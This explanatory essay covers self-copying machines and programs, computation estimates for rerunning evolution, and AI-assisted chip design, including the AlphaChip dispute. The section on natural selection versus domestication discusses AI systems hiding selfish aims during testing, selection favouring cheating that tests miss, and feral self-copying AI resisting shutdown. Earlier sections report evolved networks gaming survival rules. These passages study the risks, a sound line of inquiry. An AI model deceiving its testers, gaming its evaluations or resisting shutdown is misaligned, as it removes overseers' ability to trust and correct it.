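Von Neumann never fully worked out the floating machine, and he left out fuel, energy and force. To get a rigorous proof, he moved the design to an imaginary grid of squares. Each square is in one of 29 states, and its next state depends only on its present state and those of its four neighbours. Patterns of squares replace the girders and muscles. He had nearly finished the design when he died in 1957.

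*From Idea to Reality* dates the first implementation, which simplified the design somewhat, to 1995. The machine occupied 6,329 squares, and its description took up 145,315, about 23 times as many. Making one copy took about 63 billion steps. That would have taken years on the computers of the time, but a modern desktop computer with a better simulation method needs only minutes.

A machine that only copies itself can be far simpler than von Neumann's. In 1984, Christopher Langton designed a loop of 86 squares that copies itself by circulating its own instructions. A passage in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* calls universal construction "absurdly overkill" for anyone who only wants self-replication. But Langton's loop can build only more loops. Von Neumann's machine can build whatever its description specifies, so changing the description could, in principle, lead to any other machine.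 The physicist Freeman Dyson saw the same advantage in living things, which became more complex by extending their genetic instructions without changing the basic chemistry that carries them out.

### Production closure and material closure

Von Neumann's machine builds its copies from finished parts, such as muscles and girders, that float within reach. He admitted that by starting with such parts he had "thrown half of the problem out the window", and perhaps the more important half. For a real machine, someone or something has to make the parts.

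A self-copying machine has *production closure* if it can make all its own parts, and *material closure* if it can gather all its raw materials from its surroundings. *Are self replicating machines feasible* points out that the machine must also make every tool it uses to make the parts, which greatly lengthens the list of things it has to produce.

Consider an invented robot with 27 parts, which lives beside a heap of metal ore and scrap:

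| Part | Number needed | How the robot gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | 1 | Casts it from iron |
| Gears | 20 | Cuts them from iron |
| Motors | 4 | Winds them from iron and copper |
| Cutting tool | 1 | Grinds it from steel |
| Control chip | 1 | Cannot make it |

The robot can make 26 of its 27 parts, or 96%, but not its chip. If it starts with ten spare chips, it and its offspring can build ten more robots in total before they run out of chips. If a supplier delivers ten chips a month instead, the population grows by ten robots a month, whether there are already 20 robots or 20,000. Growth would be exponential if the robots could make their own chips, but because they can't, the supplier sets the rate.

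Material closure can fail even when the robot has all the instructions it needs. If the heap runs out of copper, for example, the robot can't wind a motor.

To fix this, designers could give the robot a machine for making chips. But this machine might need lenses, vacuum pumps and very pure chemicals, none of which the robot can make, so each of these needs another machine. According to *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the list of required parts eventually stops growing if each part requires, on average, fewer than one new part to make it. A list that starts with 100 parts grows to 200 if the average is 0.5, and to 1,000 if it is 0.9. If the average is 1 or more, the list never stops growing.

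Freitas and Gilbreath observe that human industry as a whole already has production closure, because it can make all the machines it uses to make other machines. This is good evidence that a closed set of machines exists, but not that the set is small, and people currently fill many gaps in it by operating, repairing and adjusting the equipment. Nobody knows how small a self-sufficient set of machines could be.

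The system must also make enough of each part, and make them fast enough. If the robot in the example could wind only three motors before it wore out, it would never complete an offspring, even with an unlimited supply of chips.

### Wooden blocks and model trains

Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist, built the simplest physical self-copying devices in the 1950s. He cut wooden blocks in two shapes, A and B, that could hook together as either A-B or B-A. He put loose blocks in a narrow channel, too low for them to pass over one another, and shook it from side to side. The blocks bumped into each other but never joined.

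If Penrose first put in a pair already hooked together as A-B, that pair tilted the blocks that hit it into the right position to hook together, forming more A-B pairs. A B-A pair likewise produced only B-A pairs, so the blocks had a very simple form of heredity with two possible types.

In Penrose's models, the surroundings provided nearly everything needed for copying. He supplied finished blocks whose shape made copying possible, a channel that kept them lined up, and the energy that moved them. He later designed more elaborate blocks that could copy chains of any length, and so any amount of information. But for evolution to improve the chains, the information would have to affect how well they reproduced, which it didn't in his working models.

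In 1958, Homer Jacobson, a chemist at Brooklyn College, did something similar with a model railway. Two kinds of electrically equipped car ran around an oval track. Jacobson parked one of each kind on a siding. This pair detected passing cars and switched the points to send one of each kind onto the next siding, where they formed a second pair. Jacobson supplied the track, the electricity and the complete cars. He also put the assembly instructions in each car of the first kind before it set off, so his machine never had to copy its own description, the part of reproduction that von Neumann had considered fundamental.

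### Robots that assemble copies from modules

Victor Zykov, Hod Lipson and two colleagues at Cornell University described a more capable machine in *Nature* in 2005. It was a tower of four identical cubes, each about 10 centimetres across. Every cube could swivel along a diagonal cut and had electromagnets on its faces for gripping other cubes. The tower built a copy of itself in about two and a half minutes by bending over, picking up cubes and stacking them. The new tower helped by moving during its own construction.

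People put new cubes at two fixed points as the robot used them up, and the table supplied the power. Each cube already contained a motor, magnets and a small computer that held the program. The robot had to make only a few movements in the right order, since almost all the complexity was in the cubes. Von Neumann had warned that choosing parts that are too large defines the problem away. Freitas and Gilbreath give the extreme case of a robot that "reproduces" by inserting a fuse into an otherwise finished robot.

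Still, the cubes were an advance on Penrose's blocks, because the robot moved under its own control and the same cubes could form many other shapes. But the copying couldn't improve the cubes themselves: a mutation in the program might produce a taller tower, but it wouldn't make the magnets stronger.

In 2025, Lipson also published work with a team at Columbia University on what it called "robot metabolism." The team's robots are made of bars that lengthen and shorten and have magnets at their ends. Loose bars can join into flat shapes, which can fold into three-dimensional ones. In one experiment, a pyramid-shaped robot picked up an extra bar, used it like a walking stick, and moved downhill about two-thirds faster. This is growth rather than reproduction, but the machine did gain an ability by adding material from its surroundings. The bars were again supplied finished, each with its own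 motors, battery and electronics.

### Printers that print printer parts

The robots made of cubes assemble themselves but make no parts. Adrian Bowyer, an engineer at the University of Bath, worked instead on RepRap, a 3D printer that builds objects from melted plastic. It can print many of the brackets, gears and joints in its own design, but it doesn't assemble them. Bowyer's project completed its first copy in 2008.

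An early RepRap could print about half of its own parts, not counting screws and other fasteners. Its owner had to buy the plastic and the remaining parts, including the motors, electronics, metal rods and heated nozzle, and then assemble the machine, which could take days.

The share of its parts that a RepRap can print makes it look closer to production closure than it is. Printing more plastic brackets would raise that share without bringing the machine closer to making a motor or a chip. As in the example of the invented robot, even a machine that made 96% of its parts would depend entirely on the supplier of the last part for growth.

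RepRap designs improved over many generations. Owners altered the design files, printed the altered parts for new machines and shared the versions that worked. The files acted as a heritable description, but people thought of most of the changes and decided which ones to keep.

### NASA's lunar factory

The most detailed plan for a machine with both kinds of closure came from a ten-week summer study that NASA helped sponsor in 1980. Freitas and Gilbreath edited the results. The study proposed landing a 100-ton "seed" factory on the Moon, where it would use sunlight and lunar soil to make everything it needed to build another.

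The factory would be a disc about 120 metres across. Five robots would first pave the site by melting soil into slabs of rock with focused sunlight. Other robots would dig soil from a pit around the edge and carry it to a chemical plant, which would separate it into useful elements. One section would turn these into parts, another would assemble the parts into machines, and a roof of solar cells would supply about 1.7 megawatts. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, which summarises the design, the seed would include a chip-making plant of about seven tons.

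The factory would take a year to set up and another year to make 100 tons of its own components. Freitas and Zachary (1981) chose 100 tons partly because it was roughly the payload of four Apollo missions, and partly because some equipment could not be made much smaller. The one-year copying time was a trial value, chosen for similar reasons. They then estimated what such a factory would need and found the results consistent, but they called the figures crude. Their power estimates ranged from about 0.5 to 11.5 megawatts.

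The study examined material closure more carefully. For each chemical element, it calculated how much soil the factory would have to process to build one kilogram of itself:

R = O ÷ (E × I),

where O is the element's share of the factory's mass, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction that the chemical plant manages to extract, which the study took to be 93%. If the plant takes all the elements it needs from the same soil, the element with the highest R determines how much the robots have to dig.

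Suppose 1% of the factory's mass were copper wire. Lunar soil contains only 14.4 parts per million of copper, so R would be about 750, and each 100-ton copy would require 75,000 tons of soil. If the same mass of wire were aluminium, which makes up 6.8% of the soil, R for the wire would be only 0.16, and some other element would set the limit.

Designs with fewer and more common elements therefore need much less soil. A factory with the same mix of 84 elements as United States industry would have to process 2,984 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of factory. The study's own design used 18 elements and needed only 45 kilograms. In every case, the first 90% of the factory's mass required only 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory, and the last few per cent accounted for nearly all the digging.

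Freitas and Gilbreath concluded that it might be more economical to make 90–95% of each factory on the Moon and send the rest, which they called "vitamins", from Earth. Earlier studies of space manufacturing had reached similar figures. Vitamins make sense for one or two copies, but they limit growth. If each new factory needs five tons of them, ten doublings would require more than 5,000 tons from Earth, about 50 times the mass of the original seed. Partly for this reason, the design aimed for complete closure.

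Closure by element is also much weaker than production closure. It shows that the soil contains enough silicon for the chips, but not that a seven-ton plant could turn that silicon into chips without human operators. The study specified such a plant because the design required one, and nobody has built anything like it.

### What copying would gain

The case for a self-copying factory is clearest for very large jobs. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, an earlier working group calculated that a 100-ton plant that couldn't copy itself would need 6,000 years to make a million tons of solar cells on the Moon.

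Freitas and Zachary estimated that their factory could grow to an output of about a million tons a year within ten years. This assumes that all existing factories work together on each new one, so each new one starts contributing sooner. If each factory builds only its own copy, their formula gives 512 factories after ten years, with a combined output of about 51,000 tons a year, or about a twentieth of the original estimate.

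*Bootstrapping Space Industry*, a later plan by Philip Metzger and colleagues, doesn't need a complete factory at the start. As little as 12 tons of equipment would be landed on the Moon over about 20 years, beginning with machines that can't fully copy themselves. People on Earth would operate the robots by remote control. Each generation of equipment would make more of the next, until the system needed no further deliveries and could run by itself. It would then have a mass of at least 156 tons, including 60 humanoid robots. Compared with the NASA study, the plan requires much less capable machines at the start but much more human work, because people have to guide the equipment through every generation.

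Neither plan follows the self-replication-first route all the way. In the NASA study, later factories would be better than the first, but through "remote design and control" from Earth rather than through random changes and selection. The factory would also need considerable intelligence before it could copy itself, because it would have to run a mine, a chemical plant and an assembly line automatically. Edward Moore, an American mathematician who proposed self-copying machines for the seashore in 1956, advised against letting them evolve, in case they acquired undesirable traits.

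The information such a factory needs is no longer a serious obstacle. Freitas and Zachary estimated that a full description of the seed would take 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. The half of the problem that von Neumann worked on now has a good solution on paper and in simulation, but making the parts remains unsolved. Ellery wrote in 2018 that no engineered machine could yet replicate itself as a living cell does, and neither the RepRap nor the modular robots come close.

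### Why software copies so easily

A program can copy itself in a fraction of a second because the computer supplies the storage, the energy and the machinery for copying. The program only has to request the copy, and the computer serves as both Penrose's channel and his blocks.

Software therefore seems to have production closure if we count only the program, since every part of it is information that a computer can copy. But running a program also takes hardware, which copying the program doesn't produce. Suppose each copy of a program needs a whole computer, and the number of copies doubles every minute in a building with 1,000 computers. Starting from one copy, the program occupies 512 computers after nine minutes and all 1,000 during the tenth. Any further copies have to wait or share a computer, which slows down every copy running on it.

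An AI model that copied itself would face the same limit as the invented robot, which can make every part of itself except the control chip. The model could copy its software, but each working copy would need chips made in other people's factories.

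## Whether copying and selection can produce a designer

The descendants of a self-copying machine can improve only if the copies differ and the differences affect how many copies each one makes. Selection can then build up abilities that nobody designed, and one of these might eventually be the ability to design. Life on Earth has done this once, in about four billion years. Since 1953, researchers have repeated some of the early steps with programs that copy themselves, but no experiment has come close to producing a designer.

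### The conditions for natural selection

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, use three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin formulated in 1970:

- The members of a population differ from one another.
- These differences affect how well they survive and reproduce.
- Offspring tend to inherit the differences that matter.

None of the conditions requires a living thing, so machines and programs can meet them. Most computer viruses fail the first because their copies are identical, and Penrose's chains of blocks failed the second.

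### The copying-error limit

Selection needs some copying errors, but too many will destroy improvements faster than selection can spread them. Suppose an improved program makes *s* copies of itself in the time a rival makes one. Each instruction has a chance *u* of going wrong during copying, and the program has *L* instructions that matter. The chance that a copy is intact is then (1 − *u*)ᴸ, and the improved version gains ground only if

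*s* × (1 − *u*)ᴸ > 1.

Biologists call this limit the *error threshold*. In the Avida experiments described below, *u* was 0.0025. At that rate, an improvement that doubles a program's rate of reproduction can spread only if the program has fewer than about 277 instructions that matter. With 300, only 47% of copies are intact, so the improved version leaves 0.94 good copies for every copy of its rival and gradually disappears. If the improvement raises the rate of reproduction by only 10%, the limit drops to 38 instructions, so small improvements are the first to be lost.

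A longer description needs more accurate copying. Boudry and Friederich give an error rate for DNA of about one letter in 100,000 before the cell makes corrections, and at most about one in ten billion afterwards. For an improvement that doubles reproduction, the formula gives a limit of about 69,000 letters without correction and about seven billion with it. The human genome has about three billion. Computers copy files so accurately that experimenters usually have to add errors on purpose.

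### Barricelli's numbers and Ray's parasites

The mathematician Nils Aall Barricelli ran the first of these experiments in 1953, on von Neumann's computer in Princeton. His organisms were strings of numbers that copied themselves within the computer's memory. In *Numerical Examples of Evolutionary Processes* (2026), a new English translation of his account, Barricelli argues that evolution like that of living things needs at least one more principle, and suggests symbiosis. He therefore chose rules that made the numbers depend on one another to reproduce.

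According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Nils A. Barricelli*, new species, parasites and predators appeared without anyone programming them. But successful organisms stayed the same for many generations before suddenly changing. They only reproduced, so they had little use for greater complexity. Barricelli later had organisms competing for the same space play a simple game for it, using strategies encoded in their numbers. After 2,300 generations, they played slightly but measurably better.

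The biologist Thomas Ray started with a more capable organism, an 80-instruction program he had written to copy itself (Ray, 1991, *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*). He put it into a simulated computer called Tierra, which had room for 60,000 instructions. About 375 copies soon filled most of the memory, and the system began deleting programs to make room for new ones. Copying flipped about one bit in every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions, so between 3% and 8% of the ancestor's copies contained an error.

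One of these errors made a program measure its length only to its middle, so it copied just its first 45 instructions and left out the copying routine. Tierra stopped programs from overwriting one another but let them run one another's code, so the short program reproduced as a parasite, using its neighbours' copying routines. Its small size gave it an advantage. Some hosts of 79 instructions then became immune, and a parasite of 51 instructions got around the immunity. Other programs took over the parasites' processors and used them to copy their own code. These programs drove the parasites to extinction and gave rise to programs that could reproduce only in groups. Cheater programs then exploited the groups.

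Ray had planned none of this, but nearly all of it involved copying faster or using another program's copying routine. When he gave longer programs more processor time, their length stayed near 80 instructions for a long time, jumped to several hundred, and then grew little more. He had also made evolution easier by inventing a language of only 32 instructions, since he noted that almost any random change to ordinary machine code breaks the program.

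### Avida and the need for stepping stones

Avida, a later system, rewards programs for doing something besides copying themselves. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used it to test whether selection could produce an ability that depends on many instructions working together. Each population began with 3,600 copies of a program that could reproduce but not calculate. The program had 50 instructions, 35 of which did nothing.

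Programs received extra processor time if they performed any of nine logical operations on strings of 32 bits. The simplest doubled a program's speed. The hardest, EQU, marks every position at which two strings agree, and performing it made a program 32 times as fast. The shortest program Lenski and colleagues could write for EQU had 19 instructions and couldn't reproduce.

EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. In another 50, Lenski and colleagues rewarded only EQU, and it never evolved, although these populations produced more distinct programs. The simpler operations had helped EQU evolve because each was rewarded on its own and supplied parts for the next. No particular one was essential. When they removed the reward for one or two of the simpler operations, EQU still evolved in 34% of populations.

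The path also included backward steps. In one population, a mutation cut a program's reproduction rate by more than half, and the next mutation produced EQU. When Lenski and colleagues reversed the harmful mutation, EQU disappeared. The best agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine, which uses selection but starts from an intelligent model, also descended from agents that scored worse than their parents.

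Avida provides good evidence that blind selection can assemble a complicated ability. But people chose the nine operations and gave larger rewards for harder ones. Once a program could perform all nine, as the winner in one population eventually did, further calculating ability brought no more reward.

### Self-copying programs from random code

Ray and Lenski's team wrote their first replicators by hand, but *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) started with about 131,000 random programs, each 64 bytes long, in a language with ten instructions. The system repeatedly joined two programs end to end, ran the result and split it again. Programs could overwrite themselves and their partners, and nothing rewarded any particular behaviour.

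In 40% of runs, programs that copied themselves took over within 16,000 rounds. They took over about as often when the researchers turned off random mutation, but in only 3 of 1,000 runs that lasted 128 rounds. The researchers concluded that self-copying programs arose mainly because programs rewrote one another, not because of mutation or a lucky start.

*BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that shares two authors with the original paper, weakens this conclusion. It used a test that detects a replicator before it spreads. The original system, which runs programs in pairs, produced its first replicator after about five million programs on average. Drawing completely random programs took 29 million, but drawing programs with a better mix of bytes, about half of them useful, took only 94,000. Running programs in pairs is therefore not an especially powerful way to find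 replicators, although a replicator still needs other programs to overwrite in order to spread.

Some languages make the first step much harder. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tried a language with a single instruction, in which their shortest handwritten replicator was 60 bytes long, and a variant in which it was 25. No replicator appeared in either, even after billions of runs. The chance that 25 random bytes match one particular sequence is about one in 10⁶⁰, though other sequences might also replicate.

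Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, started with random programs and rewarded those that calculated correctly. They divided about 524,000 programs, each 32 bytes long, into 32 groups and gave each group a different polynomial to calculate, such as a quadratic. A program that got the right answers always got the chance to interact with another program, while one that failed got it 30% of the time. A successful program still had to copy itself.

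The first replicators needed all 32 bytes for copying, and as they spread, the number of solved problems fell. Replicators that used a single instruction to copy a whole block of memory then replaced them. These needed only a few bytes for copying, which left room for calculation. The change also happened without rewards, because errors broke the new replicators less often, but rewards made it much faster. Selection had improved the copying machinery itself, which is as close as these experiments come to recursive self-improvement. However, the new machinery didn't make the programs better at finding their next improvement.

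Groups that never mixed solved nothing harder than linear problems. When 5% of pairings drew a partner from the whole population, solutions to easy problems spread to other groups and again served as stepping stones, this time to quadratics and cubics. Longer polynomials eventually hit the 32-byte limit.

Cicala and colleagues also tried a version in which the system copied the programs. These programs solved more of the hard problems than programs that had to copy themselves, since they could use all their memory for calculation.

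### Survival without rewards

Schmidgall and Hays (2021), in *Evolutionary self-replication as a mechanism for producing artificial intelligence*, asked whether survival alone could lead to intelligent behaviour. They put small neural networks into a row of cells and gave each network a task, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart. A network died if the pole fell. While it lived, there was a chance at every step that the system would place an altered copy of it in an empty neighbouring cell. The system did not score the networks.

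The first 200 networks kept the pole up for about 100 steps on average. After about 300 networks, one appeared that never dropped it. Its descendants filled the row, and deaths stopped. Without deaths, no cells became empty, so reproduction and selection stopped too.

In video games, networks selected for survival often found ways to last without playing well. In Pong, they found a position from which the computer opponent returned the ball to the same spot forever. In Space Invaders, they destroyed all but one alien, because destroying the last would have ended the game. Schmidgall and Hays got more useful behaviour when networks also had to earn energy, for example by scoring points or moving forward.

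A walking task with random movements was harder. Whenever the population improved, it soon crashed, sometimes to extinction. Schmidgall and Hays suspected that a network's single life was too short to show whether its behaviour was good or just lucky. As expected from the error limit, the population became stable when only 10% of offspring received mutations, which let good networks leave many exact copies.

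### Why complexity stops growing

*Open-ended evolution* means evolution that keeps producing new and more complex forms without reaching a limit set by the experimenter. Ray used the term for Tierra, but neither Tierra nor any later system has matched the long growth in complexity from bacteria to animals.

Experimenters can lift individual limits by allowing longer programs or adding harder tasks. Cicala and colleagues, for instance, reached polynomials of the sixth degree by doubling the number of groups. But a longer list of tasks is still finite. Living things set one another new problems, as when faster prey force predators to become faster too. Another Avida study, *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, imitated this with parasites that infected a host by performing the same logical operation as the host. Hosts evolved more complex operations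 when parasites evolved alongside them, but only operations that Avida offered.

Nobody knows whether the main obstacle is the simplicity of these worlds, the languages their programs use or the small scale of the experiments. If scale is the problem, more computing power might solve it.

### The computation needed to repeat evolution

In 2012, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to simulate every nervous system that has evolved on Earth. They assumed that 10²⁵ neurons were alive at any time for a billion years, and that the simulation had to finish in one year. It would need between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second, depending mostly on how much detail each simulated neuron needs. The upper figure assumes about 10¹⁰ operations per neuron for each simulated second.

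Ajeya Cotra made a similar estimate in a 2020 report on AI timelines, as one of several "anchors" for the computation needed to train a transformative AI. For the evolution anchor, Cotra multiplied the time since the first neurons by a guess at how much computation all animals performed in a typical second, treating most of them as tiny worms. The result was about 10⁴¹ operations, which would take a million computers, each performing a billion billion operations a second, about three billion years. Cotra gave this anchor a weight of only 10% and expected that developers would probably find a method that needed less computation.

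Both estimates count what happens in nervous systems and leave out the bodies, food, predators and weather that shaped them. Simulating those in detail could take far more computation. On the other hand, developers could select directly for intelligence, whereas evolution also selected for traits such as immune systems and thick fur. Developers could also use much shorter generations than the many animals that take years to reproduce. Nobody knows how many of the 41 zeros these changes would remove.

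A more basic objection is that evolution on Earth may have been lucky. Intelligent beings exist only on planets where intelligence evolved, so they will find a success in their own past however rare success is. If intelligence evolves on one suitable planet in a million, developers should expect to need a million reruns, and Cotra's figure becomes 10⁴⁷. Avida shows the same effect on a small scale. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations, but someone who saw only those 23 would think it was bound to evolve.

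Shulman and Bostrom looked for evidence that this bias doesn't affect. Crows and octopuses solve difficult problems, and their ancestors separated from ours hundreds of millions of years ago. Human observers could have existed without clever octopuses, so the octopuses are evidence that some of the steps are fairly easy. They provide little evidence about steps before the split, such as the origin of life, or about the last step to human intelligence, which no other surviving species has taken.

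### From blind mutation to deliberate design

Machines that choose their own changes would not have to rely on selection alone to improve. *The Next Evolution* describes several alternatives to blind mutation. A machine could make *directed mutations*, changes to its offspring's description that serve a particular goal. It could also pass on what it had learned, for example by copying the state of its control system into its offspring. Biologists call this *Lamarckian* inheritance. More radically, it could design a better machine and build that instead of a copy. When Taylor and Dorin wrote, they knew of no serious scientific work on this last idea.

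Suppose, for illustration, that one random change in 1,000 is an improvement. A machine that can't predict which change will help has to build and test about 1,000 offspring to find it. If it could predict effects well enough to reject 99% of the bad changes without losing the good one, it would have to build only about 11. If that improvement then raised the rejection rate to 99.9%, finding the next one would take about two offspring. The process becomes recursive self-improvement in the full sense when better offspring are also better designers. In von Neumann's scheme, the designer could be part D, the heritable device with no role in copying. It would edit the description before the copier duplicated it, and could edit its own blueprint too.

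In Nautilus' *How Intelligent Could Life Be Without Natural Selection?*, the zoologist Arik Kershenbaum argues that random mutation is useful only because evolution lacks foresight. A machine able to predict that longer legs would help could simply build them. It would still face trade-offs, since a body made for swimming is not the best one for flying. Its offspring would also have to compete with other machines.

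A crude designer would be hard to evolve because it takes up memory and energy and many of its changes will fail. Selection will keep it only if it already helps the machine reproduce. Planning and tool use helped animals reproduce long before anyone could edit a gene. Avida's populations needed similar intermediate rewards to evolve EQU, a logic function vastly simpler than design. No experiment has yet provided a series of steps that leads from copying to design, and nobody knows what the steps would be.

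### Natural selection or domestication

Some researchers think selection already acts on AI through the market. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection because there are many systems, they differ, and developers copy the successful ones. Natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures, so he expects competition between companies and countries to favour AI systems that are deceptive and seek power.

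Boudry and Friederich accept that the conditions hold but reject the conclusion. Dog breeding also meets them, yet it has produced many gentle, obedient animals because breeders decide which dogs reproduce. By this standard AI is still domesticated, since GPT-5 did not evolve from GPT-4 through competition in the wild. AI systems now do much of the work of building their successors, but people still decide which ones to build and release.

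They add that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In the typical case, offspring inherit small, random changes from one or two parents. AI developers make large, deliberate changes and borrow ideas from competitors, so one system can inherit from many others. A machine that designed its own successors would be even less Darwinian, because it would plan the changes and choose between the results.

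Domesticated AI systems could still be dangerous. People have bred aggressive dogs, and an army could select AI systems for their ability to kill. Competition might also push developers to select for traits they would rather avoid. Boudry and Friederich reply that air travel and nuclear power are competitive industries that became safer thanks to regulation and customers who cared about safety. They concede that AI has more uses than either technology and that its developers understand much less about how it works.

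This last difference matters because breeders can select only for what they can observe. An AI system that recognised that it was being tested might hide its selfish aims. Boudry and Friederich object that this argument is circular, because the system would have to be selfish already. But selection can favour hidden cheating even if no system starts with selfish aims. If testers reject every system that visibly cheats, those that cheat in ways the tests miss will survive alongside the honest ones, and will do better than them if cheating raises their scores. In the Pong experiment, the rules for survival favoured a network that avoided finishing the game, although nobody wanted one.

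Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could evolve by blind selection if they "went feral", copying themselves without human control and competing for computing power and money. If the copies varied, selection could favour whatever traits helped them spread, including resistance to people who tried to switch them off.

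## The chip route and software that designs its own hardware

Software has helped design chips for decades, because a modern chip has too many components for people to arrange without computers. Machine learning has taken over more of the work since about 2020. The other half of the chip route, in which a new chip helps produce a better successor, has hardly begun.

### From specification to working chip

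A chip design starts with a specification, such as "run this AI model at 100 words a second on 10 watts". Engineers then choose an *architecture*, which sets how many arithmetic units the chip will have, how much memory, and how data will move between them. Simulators have long estimated how well an architecture would perform, but people had to propose it. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026) argues that AI could evaluate thousands of candidates in weeks, compared with months or years for a human team. Chip architects have to guess what software people will run when the chip is ready, and a faster search would let them choose an architecture later.

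Next, engineers describe the chip's logic in code. An ordinary program runs line by line, whereas code in Verilog, a common chip design language, describes circuits that all work at once (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Engineers used to write most of this code by hand, but language models can now write it too.

*Synthesis* turns the code into a network of *logic gates*, tiny circuits that each perform a simple operation such as AND or NOT. Software has done this automatically for decades, but engineers spent a lot of time trying different combinations of its many settings. In 2020, the design software company Synopsys released DSO.ai, which searches for good settings using *reinforcement learning*, a kind of training in which a program tries things and receives a numerical reward for good results. By 2023, customers had used DSO.ai on more than 100 commercial chips.

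*Placement* gives each component a position, and *routing* connects the components with wires. Conventional software places the millions of small components, but engineers often placed the largest blocks themselves. Google built AlphaChip to place these large blocks.

*Verification* means checking the design for errors. It continues throughout the project and often takes up much of the effort. Engineers simulate the chip under many conditions and use other software to prove that certain parts behave correctly. They used to write most of the tests by hand, but AI systems now generate tests for parts of the design that earlier tests missed. *VeriSegue* (2026) describes one such system. In an hour on an open-source processor it had not trained on, the system covered 24 percentage points more of the processor's functions than FLAME, a rival system.

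At tape-out, the company sends the factory a file with the exact shape and position of everything on the chip. The factory builds the chip in layers, and machine learning helps predict which shapes will print badly. When the first chips come back, engineers switch them on, look for faults and get software running on them, a stage called *bring-up*. AI can help write and debug that software.

### How AlphaChip places blocks

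Google researchers described AlphaChip in a 2020 preprint and a 2021 *Nature* paper. It places *macros*, large ready-made blocks such as memories. If part of a chip is divided into a grid of 900 squares, there are more than 10²⁹⁰ ways to place 100 macros on it, one to a square. Short wires save time and energy, so connected macros should be close together, but crowding them can leave too little room for the wires.

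AlphaChip works as follows:

1. Conventional software groups the small components into clusters and divides the chip's surface into a grid.
2. A neural network receives a description of the macros and their connections. It chooses a square for the first macro, then for the second, and so on until it has placed them all.
3. A conventional program places the clusters, treating the connections between components like springs that pull them together.
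4. The system estimates the quality of the layout and turns the estimate into a reward. Training then makes the choices that led to high rewards more likely.

The system then starts again with an empty grid. The reward is

R = −(W + λD + γC),

where W measures the length of the wires, D how tightly packed the components are, and C how many wires compete for the same space. Engineers set the weights λ and γ. Suppose both are 0.5, and a layout has W = 0.10, D = 0.50 and C = 0.90. Its reward is −0.80. If moving one memory raises W to 0.11 but lowers C to 0.70, the reward improves to −0.71, so AlphaChip learns to accept slightly longer wires in exchange for less congestion.

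These are quick estimates, because fully wiring and analysing every layout would take too long. The network also receives its reward only at the end, so with 100 macros it makes 100 choices first, and the reward doesn't show which of them were good. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) gives this as one reason AlphaChip needs so many attempts.

Training on other chips reduces the number of attempts the network needs. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) report in *That Chip Has Sailed* that they trained the network on 20 blocks before giving it new ones. On Ariane, an open-source processor, a network without pre-training took 48 hours to approach the quality that the pre-trained one reached in six. The more blocks the network had trained on, the better it placed new ones.

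Google has used AlphaChip on its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), the chips that run and train many of its AI models. According to Goldie and colleagues, it produced 10 of the layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in Trillium, and its lead over human experts grew each time. Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future* describes strange curved and doughnut-shaped layouts that human designers would not have risked.

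### The dispute over AlphaChip

In a 2022 paper, another group at Google reported that *simulated annealing*, a method from the 1980s, produced better layouts than AlphaChip. Simulated annealing starts with any layout and makes small random changes, such as swapping two macros. It keeps every change that improves the layout and some that make it worse, which helps it escape from layouts that no single change can improve. It accepts fewer bad changes as the search continues.

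Google declined to publish the paper after an internal committee found that the experiments didn't support its conclusions. But *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) later tested AlphaChip on public designs and also found that simulated annealing and human experts did better.

Goldie and colleagues replied that the first version of this work had not tested their method properly. It skipped the training on other chips, which they compared to testing a Go program without training it on any games. It also used 26 processes instead of 512 to generate practice layouts, stopped some training runs too early, and relied on designs for older manufacturing methods.

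Cheng and colleagues addressed most of these objections in an update in late 2025. They used the pre-trained network Google had released in August 2024, increased the number of processes to 256, doubled the recommended length of training and added designs for a modern 7-nanometre process. Simulated annealing and human experts still beat AlphaChip, and used far less computing power.

The two sides also disagree about how well AlphaChip's reward predicts the quality of the finished chip. In an early test on one design, Cheng and colleagues found correlations of only about 0.05 to 0.26 between the overall estimate used for the reward and the finished chip's wire length, power use and timing. Goldie and colleagues answer that a weak positive correlation can be enough for training, and that the test left out most of the available layouts. But if the correlation is this weak, AlphaChip could earn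 much higher rewards without making the chip much better.

Google's best evidence comes from a private study in May 2020, in which engineers ranked layouts for 20 TPU blocks without knowing which method had produced them, and seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial program by 13 to 4, with three ties, and another by 15 to 1, with four ties. The software licences forbid Google from naming the programs in a public comparison, and outsiders can't repeat the study because the TPU designs are secret.

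Igor Markov, who had helped write the unpublished Google paper, accused the AlphaChip researchers of questionable practices. *Nature* investigated and published an addendum in September 2024 that upheld the original work. Both sides have commercial interests, since Markov worked for Synopsys and Goldie and Mirhoseini later founded a chip design company.

Both sets of results could be right, because a network trained on earlier TPU blocks may do very well on new TPU blocks and worse on unfamiliar public designs. Google's repeated use of AlphaChip is good evidence that its layouts are useful, but the public tests give no reason to think that reinforcement learning is better at placement in general. *Reinforcement Learning Policy as Macro Regulator Rather than Macro Placer* (Xue, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses reinforcement learning to adjust a finished layout instead of starting with an empty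 grid, and reports significant gains in power, performance and area.

### AI's share of recent commercial chips

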